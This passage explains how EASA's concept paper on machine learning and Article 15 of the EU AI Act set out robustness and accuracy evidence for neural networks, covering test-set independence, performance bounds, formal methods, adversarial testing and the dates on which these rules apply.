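The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. EASA asks applicants to verify a trained model's stability across the whole operational design domain, using test cases with the disturbances they expect in service, such as sensor noise. The tests must include normal, unusual and extreme cases. For robustness in adverse conditions, EASA also asks for adversarial test cases and inputs from outside the domain. It considers formal methods promising for this purpose but currently limited to local evaluations.

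EASA leaves applicants to define and document their own acceptable level of instability, depending on the use. Levy and Perl want the authority to set a limit instead.

Other parts of the guidance match the statistical requirements described earlier. For safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the training or validation data. EASA warns that changing the model in response to test results may require a new test set. It also asks for numerical bounds on how far performance in service can fall below performance in development. Bounds based on the complexity of a large network are usually too loose to be useful, so EASA points to bounds computed from a large separate test set, as in the Hoeffding calculation.

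*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods meet EASA's objectives. In a trial called *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace applied a combination of formal methods and statistical techniques to a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last.

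Binding rules are still being prepared. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and released a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). It accepted comments on that issue until 12 August.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Levy and Perl note that neither this article nor Article 9, on risk management, specifies what form the evidence must take. A measured flip probability and a certified radius are therefore both admissible, but the Act sets no threshold for either.

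The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. Under the original text, the high-risk requirements start on 2 August 2026 in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in many regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so developers should check the latest version for the date that applies to them.

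Article 15 applies to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 amends the main EU aviation law so that future aviation rules take the high-risk requirements into account, and EASA drafted its proposed specifications in response. A similar arrangement covers cars, so a braking system like the one in Levy and Perl's example would have to satisfy vehicle rules instead of relying on Article 15 alone.

Where Article 15 applies, a test with random perturbations covers only part of it. A flip probability is relevant evidence for the paragraph on errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Another paragraph requires resilience against people who try to exploit the system's weaknesses, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. Levy and Perl's test excludes those attacks, so a developer would need separate evidence of resilience to them.
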